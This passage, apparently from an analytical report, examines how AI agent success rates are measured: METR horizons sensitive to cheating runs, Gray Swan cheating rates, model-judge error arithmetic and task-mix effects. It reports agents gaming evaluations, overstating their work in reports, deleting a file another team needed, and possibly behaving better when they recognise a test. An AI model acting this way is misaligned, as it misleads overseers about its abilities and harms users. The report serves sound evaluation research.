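This has little effect on the horizon for most models, but it determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

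| How METR counted cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure |

All three rows use the same runs. The estimate rises at least 24-fold because the slope is shallow and there are few long tasks, so rescoring a few long runs moves the whole curve. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

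Which row to use depends on the purpose of the measurement. Counting cheating as failure suits somebody deciding whether to delegate work, because an agent that fakes the result hasn't done the job. But it can underestimate ability, since an agent that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly. For an evaluator worried about what a model could do if it tried, 11.3 hours is therefore not a safe upper limit. Counting the runs as successes almost certainly overestimates ability, because it credits the agent with tasks it hasn't shown it can do.

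Leaving the runs out can bias the results. It left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The missing runs, like the uncertain sessions that OpenAI excluded, are probably not typical, since an agent has more reason to cheat on tasks it finds difficult.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. This judgement is sensible but a weak basis for an independent evaluation, because it relies on the developer's own numbers and assumes that the trend continued. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR states that this review changed none of its conclusions.

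METR believes that the wording of the task and the prompts in the agent software can both affect how often an agent cheats. Two evaluators could therefore get different time horizons for the same model because one stated the rules more clearly.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the same problem as METR. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it reports finding cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The institute points out that a model may seem to have an ability because it completed a difficult task, when it actually exploited the task or its surroundings.

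### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan directly measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The result is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

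| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates, out of 20, are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's newest models hardly cheat on this test, only a few months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers can evidently reduce a high rate. The differences between models are also large enough to distort a ranking. If two agents both pass 60% of a benchmark's tasks and nobody checks for cheating, one of them may have passed far fewer honestly.

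Gray Swan's rates can't be used to correct METR's horizons, though. Its definition is broader, covering agents that overstep a boundary or defeat the purpose of the task as well as those that fool the scoring. For example, one agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, which wouldn't necessarily have inflated a test score. The scenarios also differ, and an agent that cheats on 1% of ordinary tasks may cheat more often on a 40-hour task that it can't otherwise finish.

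A low rate of misbehaviour might also be partly due to agents recognising a test and behaving better in it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about being evaluated, and warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection.

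## When a model judges whether the agent succeeded

METR scores most of its tasks with a program, but Anthropic and OpenAI use a model to judge whether everyday sessions succeeded. To interpret the resulting success rates, readers need to know how often the judge is wrong and whether its error rate is the same for old and new agents.

### What the judge receives and returns

A judge needs the person's request and some record of the agent's work, but evaluators differ widely in how much of the work they show it. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used a prompt that showed judges only the patch, the lines of code the agent had changed. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, gave the judge a full record of computer use, with every action and a screenshot of every step, and told it to open the record before deciding. The judge returns true or false for success, a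 confidence level, a few sentences of reasoning and, for a failure, the type of mistake. It must choose true or false even when unsure, since low confidence doesn't count as failure.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave their judges the most to work with. Each judge received a bug report, the whole project with the agent's patch applied, and a command line to run the code and write its own tests. The researchers withheld the hidden tests, the official fix and the agent's messages, and cut off the internet so the judge couldn't look up the answer. The judge could fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a fault that affected how the software worked, not for poor style.

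In ordinary sessions, the user's replies also provide evidence of whether the agent succeeded, but that evidence is weak. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) had a model label more than 535,000 rounds of conversation between senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to their next request, so the conversation alone rarely confirms a success.

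### How judge errors change the success rate

Model judges make the same two kinds of error as hidden tests, and the same arithmetic applies. A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity, c, is the share of real failures that it rejects. If the true success rate is p, the observed rate is

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Anyone who knows s and c can recover the true rate:

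p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Anthropic hasn't published s and c for the judge that produced its 76% figure, so the error rates in this table are invented to illustrate what a rise from 26% to 76% could mean.

| Invented error rates | True rate at the start | True rate at the end | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95 and c = 0.80 at both dates | 8.0% | 74.7% | 66.7 points |
| s = 0.95 at both dates, c falls from 0.95 to 0.50 | 23.3% | 57.8% | 34.4 points |

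In the first row, the judge passes one in five failed sessions. Nearly all sessions fail at the start, so these mistakes account for about 18 of the 26 points in the observed success rate. By the end, few sessions fail, and the mistakes account for only about 5 points. As with hidden tests, constant error rates multiply the real rise by s + c − 1, which is 0.75 here, so the observed rise of 50 points is smaller than the real one.

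In the second row, the judge wrongly passes one failure in twenty at the start and one in two at the end. This change accounts for nearly a third of the observed rise.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The measured rate equals the true rate only at (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is 80% with the error rates in the first row. The same judge can therefore give a success rate that is almost exactly right for the current agent but three times too high for its predecessor.

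To estimate s and c, people have to grade some of the same sessions as the judge. Suppose they grade 100 real successes and 100 real failures, and find the error rates in the first row. The formula that Lee and colleagues use then gives the corrected rate at the end a margin of error of about 5 points, however many sessions the judge has read. The margin at the start is about 10 points, so the true starting rate could be anywhere from zero to 18%.

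The correction works badly for a poor judge because it divides by s + c − 1. When that number is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting s + c − 1 for each model under evaluation and treating every estimate with caution when that value is low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a poor judge in a live service where agents handle customers' transactions. It found about a fifth of the failures. If a judge like that passed every real success, an agent that succeeded half the time would appear to succeed 90% of the time.

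### How often judges are right

AgentHorizon measures s and c on long tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each instruction on a computer. The typical recording has about 120 steps. A recording paired with its own instruction counts as a success. Swapping the two instructions turns both recordings into failures that still look like competent, finished work. In one such failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, and the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the file correctly. When Lù and colleagues hid the instructions from one judge, it passed about 99% of the recordings, successes and failures alike.

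The table shows results for the 528 hardest items out of 1,373. Balanced accuracy is the average of s and c, so guessing scores 50%. The last column applies the error formula to a set of tasks where the agent succeeded on exactly half.

| Judge | How it examined the record | Successes passed (s) | Failures rejected (c) | Balanced accuracy | Rate it would report if the true rate were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
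| GPT-5.5 | With tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | With tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 66% |

The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools, is only three percentage points more accurate than Qwen reading everything at once, but on the same work one would give a success rate of 41% and the other 66%. Claude Opus 4.7 would give almost exactly the right rate while misjudging about a quarter of the tasks, because it wrongly passes about as many as it wrongly fails. If a company publishes only its judge's overall accuracy, readers can't tell whether the success rate is too high or too low.

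These figures probably understate how well today's judges do on ordinary work. The models date from the spring of 2026. Lù and colleagues also selected the hard items by running other models on them, and the judges in the table scored between 84% and 96% on the easier items. In addition, people staged the failures as near misses, without the crashes and endless loops that make many agents' failures obvious.

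Shen and colleagues tested newer judges on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a later recheck showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. Two smaller Claude models did slightly worse at high effort. The judges rejected correct patches much less often, in about 9% of all reviews of those patches.

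On patches like these, the specificity of a very capable judge is about 0.55, close to the invented 0.50. Specificity should be higher on an ordinary mix of failures, since every wrong patch in this sample had already passed a set of tests. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may also have been reasonable decisions, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks.

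Judges do much better when they only compare work with something already written down. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reports of security faults matched evidence about known ones, and agreed with two human experts in 48 of 50 cases. *SLR-Eval* (2026) used judges to check software designs against a rubric. A single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of the criteria, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%).

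A model judge that agrees with people on most checklist items may still be unreliable on whole tasks, because one misjudged item can reverse the verdict. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of 120 complete tasks (79%).

### Reading the work and running it

*OpenComputer* also graded those 120 tasks with a program that inspected the state of the software after the agent finished. The program agreed with people on 113 tasks, 18 more than the judge. The judge saw only part of the agent's terminal and had to guess the rest, while the program could check whether a file or setting had changed.

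When nobody has written such a program, evaluators can try to get the same benefit by letting the judge use tools. In the AgentHorizon results, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points but lowered Qwen's by 7. These tools only let the judge search the record and choose screenshots, and each model used different software to do so, so the comparison doesn't show what running code would add.

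Evidence from real test runs seems to help model judges. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six AI reviewers received the official test results for patches from a coding agent. Five of them then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. In another experiment the paper cites, merely telling two judges that all the tests had passed had no significant effect. However, companies don't have official test results for most everyday sessions, so a company's judge would have to produce the evidence itself.

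The Qwen Team studied how well judges do this on a demanding task, writing a complete program from a description. The judge turns the description into a checklist, examines the agent's code and gives an overall score. The researchers compared these scores with the results of the original project's tests, on 104 descriptions with up to four attempts each. They found several recurring faults in the judge's work:

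- It often read the code without running it, and passed code that merely looked right.
- When it did run tests, it tried individual functions and missed that the program as a whole wouldn't start.
- It sometimes repaired the agent's code before grading it.
- It sometimes explained away a failed test by arguing that the agent's version was acceptable.

Over four versions of the judge's prompt, the share of descriptions for which the judge picked the attempt with the best test results rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a fifth, more detailed version brought it back down to 59.6%. In a later comparison of four models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 70.4%. The attempts it rated as passing still had an average test score of only about 0.62 out of 1. Some of that shortfall may be due to tests that require details missing from the description, but a pass from this judge didn't mean that the program was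 complete.

Running code doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge's own tests can be wrong and reject a correct program. The judge also needs a working copy of whatever the agent worked on. That is easy to provide for an open-source web framework, and the 270 reviews by Opus 5.5 in the Django study cost about nine cents each. It is much harder for Anthropic's crashing training jobs, where the fault appeared on a large cluster that was being used for other work by the time anybody judged the session. In such cases the judge has to rely on whatever checks the agent ran at the time.

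### Errors that change as agents improve

In the second row of invented error rates, the judge becomes worse at spotting failures as agents improve. Li found evidence of this on coding tasks. Li took 35 public sets of results from one simple coding agent, run with different models and settings, on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Three judges graded the patches, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. The same happened with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, where the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94.

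A likely explanation is that a weak agent's failures include patches that don't address the bug at all, while a strong agent's failures are nearly right. Unfair tests could also contribute, because they fail some good patches. A better agent would write more of these patches, and judges would be correct to accept them. Unfair tests probably explain only a little of the pattern, because the maintainers in METR's study found hardly any valid work among the failed changes they examined, though those changes came from older agents. Nobody has reviewed the patches in Li's study by hand.

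Freezing the judge, by using the same model and prompt for the whole period, prevents changes in the judge from affecting the trend. But Li's judges were frozen, and their error rates still differed between agents. Regularly re-grading a fixed set of old sessions wouldn't reveal this problem, because those sessions don't include the new agent's work.

Correcting the new agent's rate with error rates measured on the old agent can make it less accurate. In Li's data, this correction increased the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by s + c − 1, which magnifies any error in the observed rate when it is below 1. If the judge's error rates differ on the new agent enough to shift the observed rate by 4 points, and s + c − 1 was 0.4 for the old agent, the corrected rate is wrong by 10 points.

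The Qwen Team draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem and argues that developers must keep improving the judge as agents improve. That is sensible in training, where developers use the judge's verdicts to train the next model and only the current agent matters. But replacing the judge partway through a series of success rates makes the earlier and later rates incomparable. To avoid this, an evaluator can have the new judge re-grade the old sessions, if the company has kept the records, and measure the new judge's errors separately at each date.

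### When judge and agent share a developer

Anthropic's judge is a Claude model grading the work of other Claude models, and studies of self-preference suggest that this could bias its grades. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared judges' rankings of their own answers to medical questions with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Because both rankings covered the same answer, its quality alone can't explain the difference. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymising the records wouldn't help much.

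*Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges' preference for other models from their own family, and cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like themselves. This bias is hard to measure because the work a judge prefers from its own family may in fact be better.

These studies compared answers with one another, whereas a judge of coding sessions passes or fails each one separately, so self-preference would presumably appear as leniency. If the judge were equally lenient towards every Claude model, this would affect the level of Anthropic's success rate more than its rise. But if the judge is a recent model and favours the models most similar to itself, it would be more lenient towards the later sessions and exaggerate the rise. A judge from the same model family as the agent may also share its blind spots. If the agent overlooks a pitfall in some programming library,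 the judge may well overlook it too.

Evaluators can use judges from several developers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each labelled the agents' work, and another model reviewed the labels without knowing which model had written each one. *TensorBench* (2026) used one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, with a special rule for agents built on the same model as one of the judges.

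A panel of judges helps less than one might expect. If three judges make independent errors and each catches 80% of failures, a majority of them catches about 90%, but if each catches only 40%, a majority catches 35%. Voting makes verdicts more consistent, even when the judges tend to be wrong. Judges' errors also aren't independent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges, two of them built on the same underlying model, tended to make the same mistakes. In *SLR-Eval*, using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised agreement with each of two human reviewers by about 1 percentage point. A company might also refuse to send its private code to a competitor's model.

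### Claims of completion and long records

A coding agent usually ends by reporting what it did, and the report can be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. A judge that read only the conversation would have seen a reasonable change and a confident explanation.

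It isn't clear how often such reports mislead judges. Li showed judges the agent's final message in some randomly chosen cases and hid it in others, and found no measurable effect on how many failed patches they accepted. But those judges could always see the patch. A judge has less to check the agent's claims against when the session produced no code, as with a diagnosis or a plan.

Evaluators can give the judge an independent record to compare with the agent's report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge receives the report and an automatically generated list of the files whose contents the agent saw. The judge can then easily catch an agent that falsely claims to have read everything. This works for claims about actions that software can log, but a log can't show whether the agent identified the real cause of a fault.

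Judges also make errors when the record of an agent's work is long. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges agreed closely with people on narrow questions about coding agents, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did. In research cited by *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), judges found only 45% of the defects in an agent's steps when its final answer was correct.

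Model judges are especially likely to miss unwanted side effects. In one AgentHorizon recording, the project update itself was fine but went to a channel that the whole company could read, and Claude Opus 4.7 still passed the recording. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 with tools correctly identified 24% of the side effects, and no other judge with tools identified more than about 12%. These figures count only cases where the judge also named the right type of mistake, so judges may have rejected some of the other recordings for a different reason.

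Long records can also make judges too strict. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges passed 84–88% of real successes when the records were shortest, but only 18–48% when they were longest. The judges were older models, and the longest records may have differed in other ways. If something similar happens with coding sessions, judges would underestimate success on long investigations, which are probably common among open-ended tasks.

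The judge in *OpenComputer* first picked out the steps that seemed relevant to each requirement and then examined only those. This makes a long record manageable, but a judge that works this way can miss a harmful action in a step it had no reason to pick.

### Auditing the judge by hand

Having people grade a random sample of the same sessions is the most dependable way to measure how far a judge's errors distort a success rate. Suppose a judge passes 76% of 2,000 open-ended sessions, and engineers grade a random 200 of them without seeing its verdicts. In those 200, the judge passes 75% and the engineers pass 64%. The judge's pass rate is 11 points too high, and subtracting that from 76% gives an estimate of 65% for all 2,000. This method doesn't require knowing s or c, or assuming that they are the same for every agent.

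Ameur and colleagues compared a more refined version of this method with the usual correction in a partly simulated test with four agents. The usual correction, which applies the same s and c to every agent, left errors of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the four correctly in 250 repetitions. With random audits, the average error for every agent was below 0.3 points.

Audits have to sample each difficulty tier separately. If 5% of a company's sessions are open-ended, a random sample of 200 sessions would include only about ten of them, and the judge's accuracy on trivial requests is weak evidence of its accuracy on vague ones. Each date also needs its own sample, because the judge's errors may have changed since the previous one.

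Anthropic could check most of its reported 50-point gain by having engineers grade only about 400 sessions. If the judge and the engineers disagreed on 15% of the sessions in the example, the margin of error around the 65% would be about 5 points. With a similar audit at the start of the period, the margin around the rise would be about 7 points.

With samples of this size, the judge adds little precision. Engineers who graded the same 200 sessions and ignored the judge would get a margin of about 7 points instead of 5. In Li's comparisons of successive agents, adding the judge's verdicts to 80 hand-graded tasks narrowed the margin by only 5%. Model judges are still useful for following thousands of sessions from month to month, but people have to provide most of the evidence that the rate is correct.

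### Why open-ended tasks are the hardest to judge

When the cause of the slow network is unknown, a judge can check that a diagnosis fits the log files, but a wrong diagnosis may fit them too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study of how agents use software tools, in which judges' agreement with the reference verdicts fell 1.5 times as fast when they had no reference answer as when they had one.

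Open-ended tasks also have several acceptable results. The engineer might be equally happy with a new network setting, a replaced cable or advice to make no changes until a planned upgrade. A judge that accepts only one kind of answer will fail the others, which lowers its sensitivity, while one that accepts anything that seems sensible will pass some plausible mistakes, which lowers its specificity.

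Human graders face the same difficulty. Even for Django bug reports, which are bounded tasks with an official fix, Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels on closer inspection. Graders would probably disagree far more about open-ended tasks such as deciding what to build next quarter. The true success rate then depends partly on whose opinion counts, and an audit can show only whether the judge agrees with the people who did the grading. Having two people grade each session independently would at least show how much they disagree.

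Some of these questions can be answered later. If the network is still fast after a month, the diagnosis was probably right, and a judge would have better evidence then than on the day of the session. But traffic may have fallen, or somebody else may have quietly fixed the real fault. Later outcomes are also hard to trace to particular sessions, and by the time they arrive, a newer model has often replaced the agent. Delayed checks are therefore too slow for a monthly success rate, but a company could apply them to a sample of old sessions to find those that its judge passed but whose results didn't last.

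## Why the measured gains were largest on open-ended tasks

Even if engineers confirmed every verdict behind a success rate, they might not know why the rate rose. The agent may have improved, the tasks may have become easier, or people may have become better at making requests. In Anthropic's data, the rate rose most on the vaguest tasks, which one might have expected to improve last. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the company's report, gives approximate readings from its chart for all four tiers.

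| Tier | September 2025 | May 2026 | Gain in points | Fall in failures | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 80% | about 90% | 10 | 50% | 2.3 times |
| Routine | 65% | 90% | 25 | 71% | 4.8 times |
| Substantial | under 40% | over 80% | 40 | 67% | 6 times |
| Open-ended | under 20% | 76% | 56 | 70% | 12.7 times |

The last three columns treat limits such as "under 80%" as exact values, in this case 80%, so they slightly understate most of the gains. The open-ended gain is 56 points rather than the 50 Anthropic reported because these columns cover eight months and Anthropic's figure covers six.

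### Room to rise

A tier that starts near 80% can't gain 50 points, so a comparison in percentage points favours tiers that start low. One way to allow for this is to compare the share of earlier failures that disappeared. Failures fell from about 80 to 24 in every 100 open-ended sessions, a drop of 70%, and from 35 to 10 in every 100 routine sessions, a drop of 71%. By this measure, the three harder tiers improved about equally, and only the trivial tier improved less.

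The answer is different when the gains are measured in odds, the number of successes for each failure. In the trivial tier, the success rate rose from 80% to 90%, which raised the odds from four successes per failure to nine, a factor of 2.25. In the open-ended tier, the odds rose from one success for every four failures to about three successes for every failure, a factor of 12.7.

The better measure depends on how agents improve. Counting failures makes sense if a new agent fixes the same share of its predecessor's failures in every tier, while using odds makes sense if improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task, which is the assumption behind METR's time-horizon curve. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to tell which assumption is closer to the truth for these sessions. The ceiling explains part of the pattern on either measure, but it explains nearly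 all the difference between the three harder tiers if one counts failures and much less if one uses odds.

Odds are also sensitive to small errors when success rates are close to 100%. If the trivial tier reached 92% rather than 90%, a difference that is easy to misread on a chart, its odds rose by a factor of 2.9.

The trivial and routine tiers both finished at about 90%, although the routine tier started some 15 points lower. Perhaps the remaining failures have little to do with difficulty. An engineer may change their mind halfway through, a server may go down, or the judge may misclassify a new request as a correction. Suppose such events cause 8% of sessions in every tier to fail, however good the agent is. Excluding these failures, the odds of success rise about 19-fold for routine sessions and 17-fold for open-ended ones, so the open-ended tier no longer has the largest gain.

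### A changed mix of tasks

A tier's success rate can also rise because people put different tasks into it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks in a tier and 10% of the hard ones. If the share of easy tasks grows, the tier's success rate rises even though the agent hasn't improved at either kind.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success rate for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24% |
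| After | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% |

A shift toward easier tasks could produce almost the rise that Anthropic reported without a better model, but the shift would have to be extreme. The gain equals the change in the share of easy tasks multiplied by the difference in success rates between easy and hard tasks. Here both are 70 percentage points, so the overall success rate rises by 49 points. If the share of easy tasks had grown by 20 points, the rate would have risen by only 14.

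Engineers could cause such a shift unintentionally, just by learning what to delegate. After a few months with Claude, an engineer may know that it is good at tracing a crash through log files and poor at redesigning an interface, both of which are open-ended tasks. If the engineer then gives Claude the crashes and keeps the redesigns, the open-ended tier becomes easier.

The mix of tasks can change quickly. In a study of 400,000 public sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months. But even if debugging had started at 40% of sessions, that would be a shift of about 20 points. Unless the staff's work changed far more than the public's, a changed mix probably explains less than half of the 50-point rise.

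People may also respond to better agents by giving them harder work, which would make the success rate understate the improvement. OpenAI reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users of Codex, its coding agent, asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour, and that users had moved from short exchanges towards longer and more difficult tasks. Heavier use could explain part of this, since someone who makes more requests is more likely to include a long one. Still, OpenAI noticed the same shift towards longer and higher-level tasks among its own researchers. Sorting tasks by difficulty removes some of the understatement, but the "open-ended" tier has no upper limit, so the work in it can keep getting harder.

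Users may also get better at the same tasks. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report on Claude's economic use that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a 10% higher success rate, and that their choice of tasks and their country didn't explain the difference. Some of the gap may exist because people who kept failing quit before six months, but even the full 10% is far too small to explain a rise from 26% to 76%.

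### Errors in sorting tasks by openness

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic had a language model assign the tiers. In *FrontierSmith*, He, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can make a similar distinction by asking GPT-5.4 Thinking to pick out open-ended programming problems, meaning those with no known best solution and several plausible approaches. The model wrongly accepted 9 of 100 bounded problems and wrongly rejected 19 of 100 open-ended ones.

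Those results are respectable, but a sorter with these error rates could still fill a small tier mostly with the wrong tasks. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 sessions are really open-ended. The sorter would put about 41 of them in the top tier, along with about 86 of the 950 bounded sessions, so about two thirds of the "open-ended" tier would be bounded work.

Anthropic's low starting success rate limits how many easier sessions could have been misplaced in the open-ended tier in September 2025. If the misplaced sessions succeeded 60% of the time, they could have made up at most a third of a tier with a 20% success rate, even if every truly open-ended session failed. Their share could have been larger if they were unusually difficult. But sorting errors could explain much of the rise only if the tier included many more easy sessions by May.

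That could happen even with an unchanged sorter, because people give less detail to an agent they trust. In September an engineer might have listed five steps for repairing a data pipeline, and by May the same engineer might have typed "the pipeline is broken again, please sort it out". The problem is the same, but the second request is much vaguer, so a sorter might move it from the routine tier to the open-ended one. The engineer with the crashing training jobs could make a vague request only because Claude could find the missing details itself.

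### Lenient verdicts on vague requests

When a request is vague, a judge has little to check the agent's answer against, so it may pass a plausible but false diagnosis. The engineer may not correct the diagnosis either, because they don't know the right answer.

A judge that became more lenient on all tasks would also raise the measured success rate most in the harder tiers, because they contain more failures that it could pass by mistake. If the judge passed half of all failed sessions in May, a true success rate of 52% in the open-ended tier would be measured as 76%, which is 24 points higher. In the trivial tier, a true rate of 80% would be measured as 90%, which is only 10 points higher.

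The low starting rate again limits this explanation. The reported rate in September was under 20%, so the judge can't have passed much more than a fifth of the failures in the open-ended tier at that time. If it had passed half of them, the reported rate would have been about 50% or more. Leniency can account for a large part of the rise only if the judge became much more lenient in eight months.

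Some growth in leniency is plausible, since Li found that judges accept more of the failed patches that stronger agents write. But leniency probably didn't affect all open-ended tasks equally, because the record can contain evidence that a crash was fixed but not that a plan for next quarter will work. The 76% figure is fairly credible if most of Anthropic's open-ended sessions are investigations and much less credible if many are proposals, but Anthropic doesn't report the proportions.

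### Small errors over many steps

Agents can improve by the same amount at everything and still gain most on the hardest tiers. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task only if it gets all n steps right, each with probability q, so its chance of success is qⁿ. The table shows how that chance changes if q rises from 87% to 97.5%.

| Steps in the task | Success at 87% per step | Success at 97.5% per step | Gain in points |
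|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 95% | 19 |
| 3 | 66% | 93% | 27 |
| 7 | 38% | 84% | 46 |
| 12 | 19% | 74% | 55 |

Apart from the first row, these rates are close to Anthropic's for routine, substantial and open-ended sessions. This shows that if open-ended sessions tend to have more steps, greater reliability at each step is enough to produce a large gain on them, without any special progress with vagueness. The resemblance isn't evidence that the agents really improved this way, because the invented step counts and chances can fit many patterns.

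Agents can become more reliable without making fewer mistakes if they correct more of the ones they make. If an agent errs on 13% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five of those errors, only 2.6% of steps are left with an error. Learning to run the program, read the error message and try again could therefore account for nearly the whole improvement in the table. Under Anthropic's rule, a session in which the agent corrects its own mistake still counts as a success, as long as the engineer didn't have to point the mistake out.

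The main weakness of this explanation is that open-ended sessions aren't necessarily long.

### Investigations with quick feedback

The debugging case suggests another reason why success rates on open-ended tasks may have risen so much. Claude could test its guesses one at a time, and a wrong guess was only a small setback that ruled out one possibility. An agent that can keep going through dozens of guesses has an advantage on these problems, even if each guess is no better than an engineer's.

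OpenAI has some evidence of this that doesn't depend on a judge. Its staff report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. People may have stopped asking colleagues for other reasons, but they would probably have started again if the agents' answers hadn't worked.

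Quick feedback also helped in an experiment that Anthropic describes as an open-ended research project. Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

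Both tasks left the method open but had a clear measure of success, at least once work had begun. Progress on such problems is weak evidence of progress on problems where feedback is slow or disputed. METR's staff graded AI-designed evaluations themselves and saw improvement, but they still found none of the designs useful.

### Training on open-ended problems

Developers may also have started to train models on more open-ended work. Programming contests supply a huge number of bounded problems with known solutions, but the two benchmarks that He and colleagues used contain only about 280 open-ended problems in total. Their system, FrontierSmith, creates new open-ended problems by altering bounded ones.

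For example, a contest problem may be to find the cheapest network of cables that connects a set of towns. A simple method solves this exactly. If the problem also limits how many cables can meet in each town, finding the cheapest network becomes impractical on a large map. A program can still add up the cost of any proposed network, so it can determine which of two answers is better without knowing the best one.

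The system then checks that the new problem is open-ended. It has a model write ten solutions and counts how many pairs of solutions use different basic strategies, which He and colleagues call idea divergence. About 42% of pairs differed on the synthetic problems, compared with 14% on difficult contest problems. Other agents write the test cases and the scoring program, and the system discards any problem for which they can't make the two consistent. Only 10% of the problems that reached this stage passed.

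He and colleagues trained two small models on 200 of these problems and tested them on FrontierCS, a benchmark of open-ended programming problems scored from 0 to 100.

| Training problems | Score of the 9-billion-parameter model | Score of the 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| 200 bounded contest problems | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| 200 synthetic open-ended problems | 10.6 | 19.8 |
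| 172 problems from FrontierCS itself | 11.2 | 14.0 |

Bounded problems helped too, but they improved the smaller model only about 40% as much as the synthetic ones did. Rewarding that model at random on the FrontierCS problems raised its score to just 3.0, so exposure to the format alone can't explain the gains. The trained models' scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each model every ten training steps and reported its best result.

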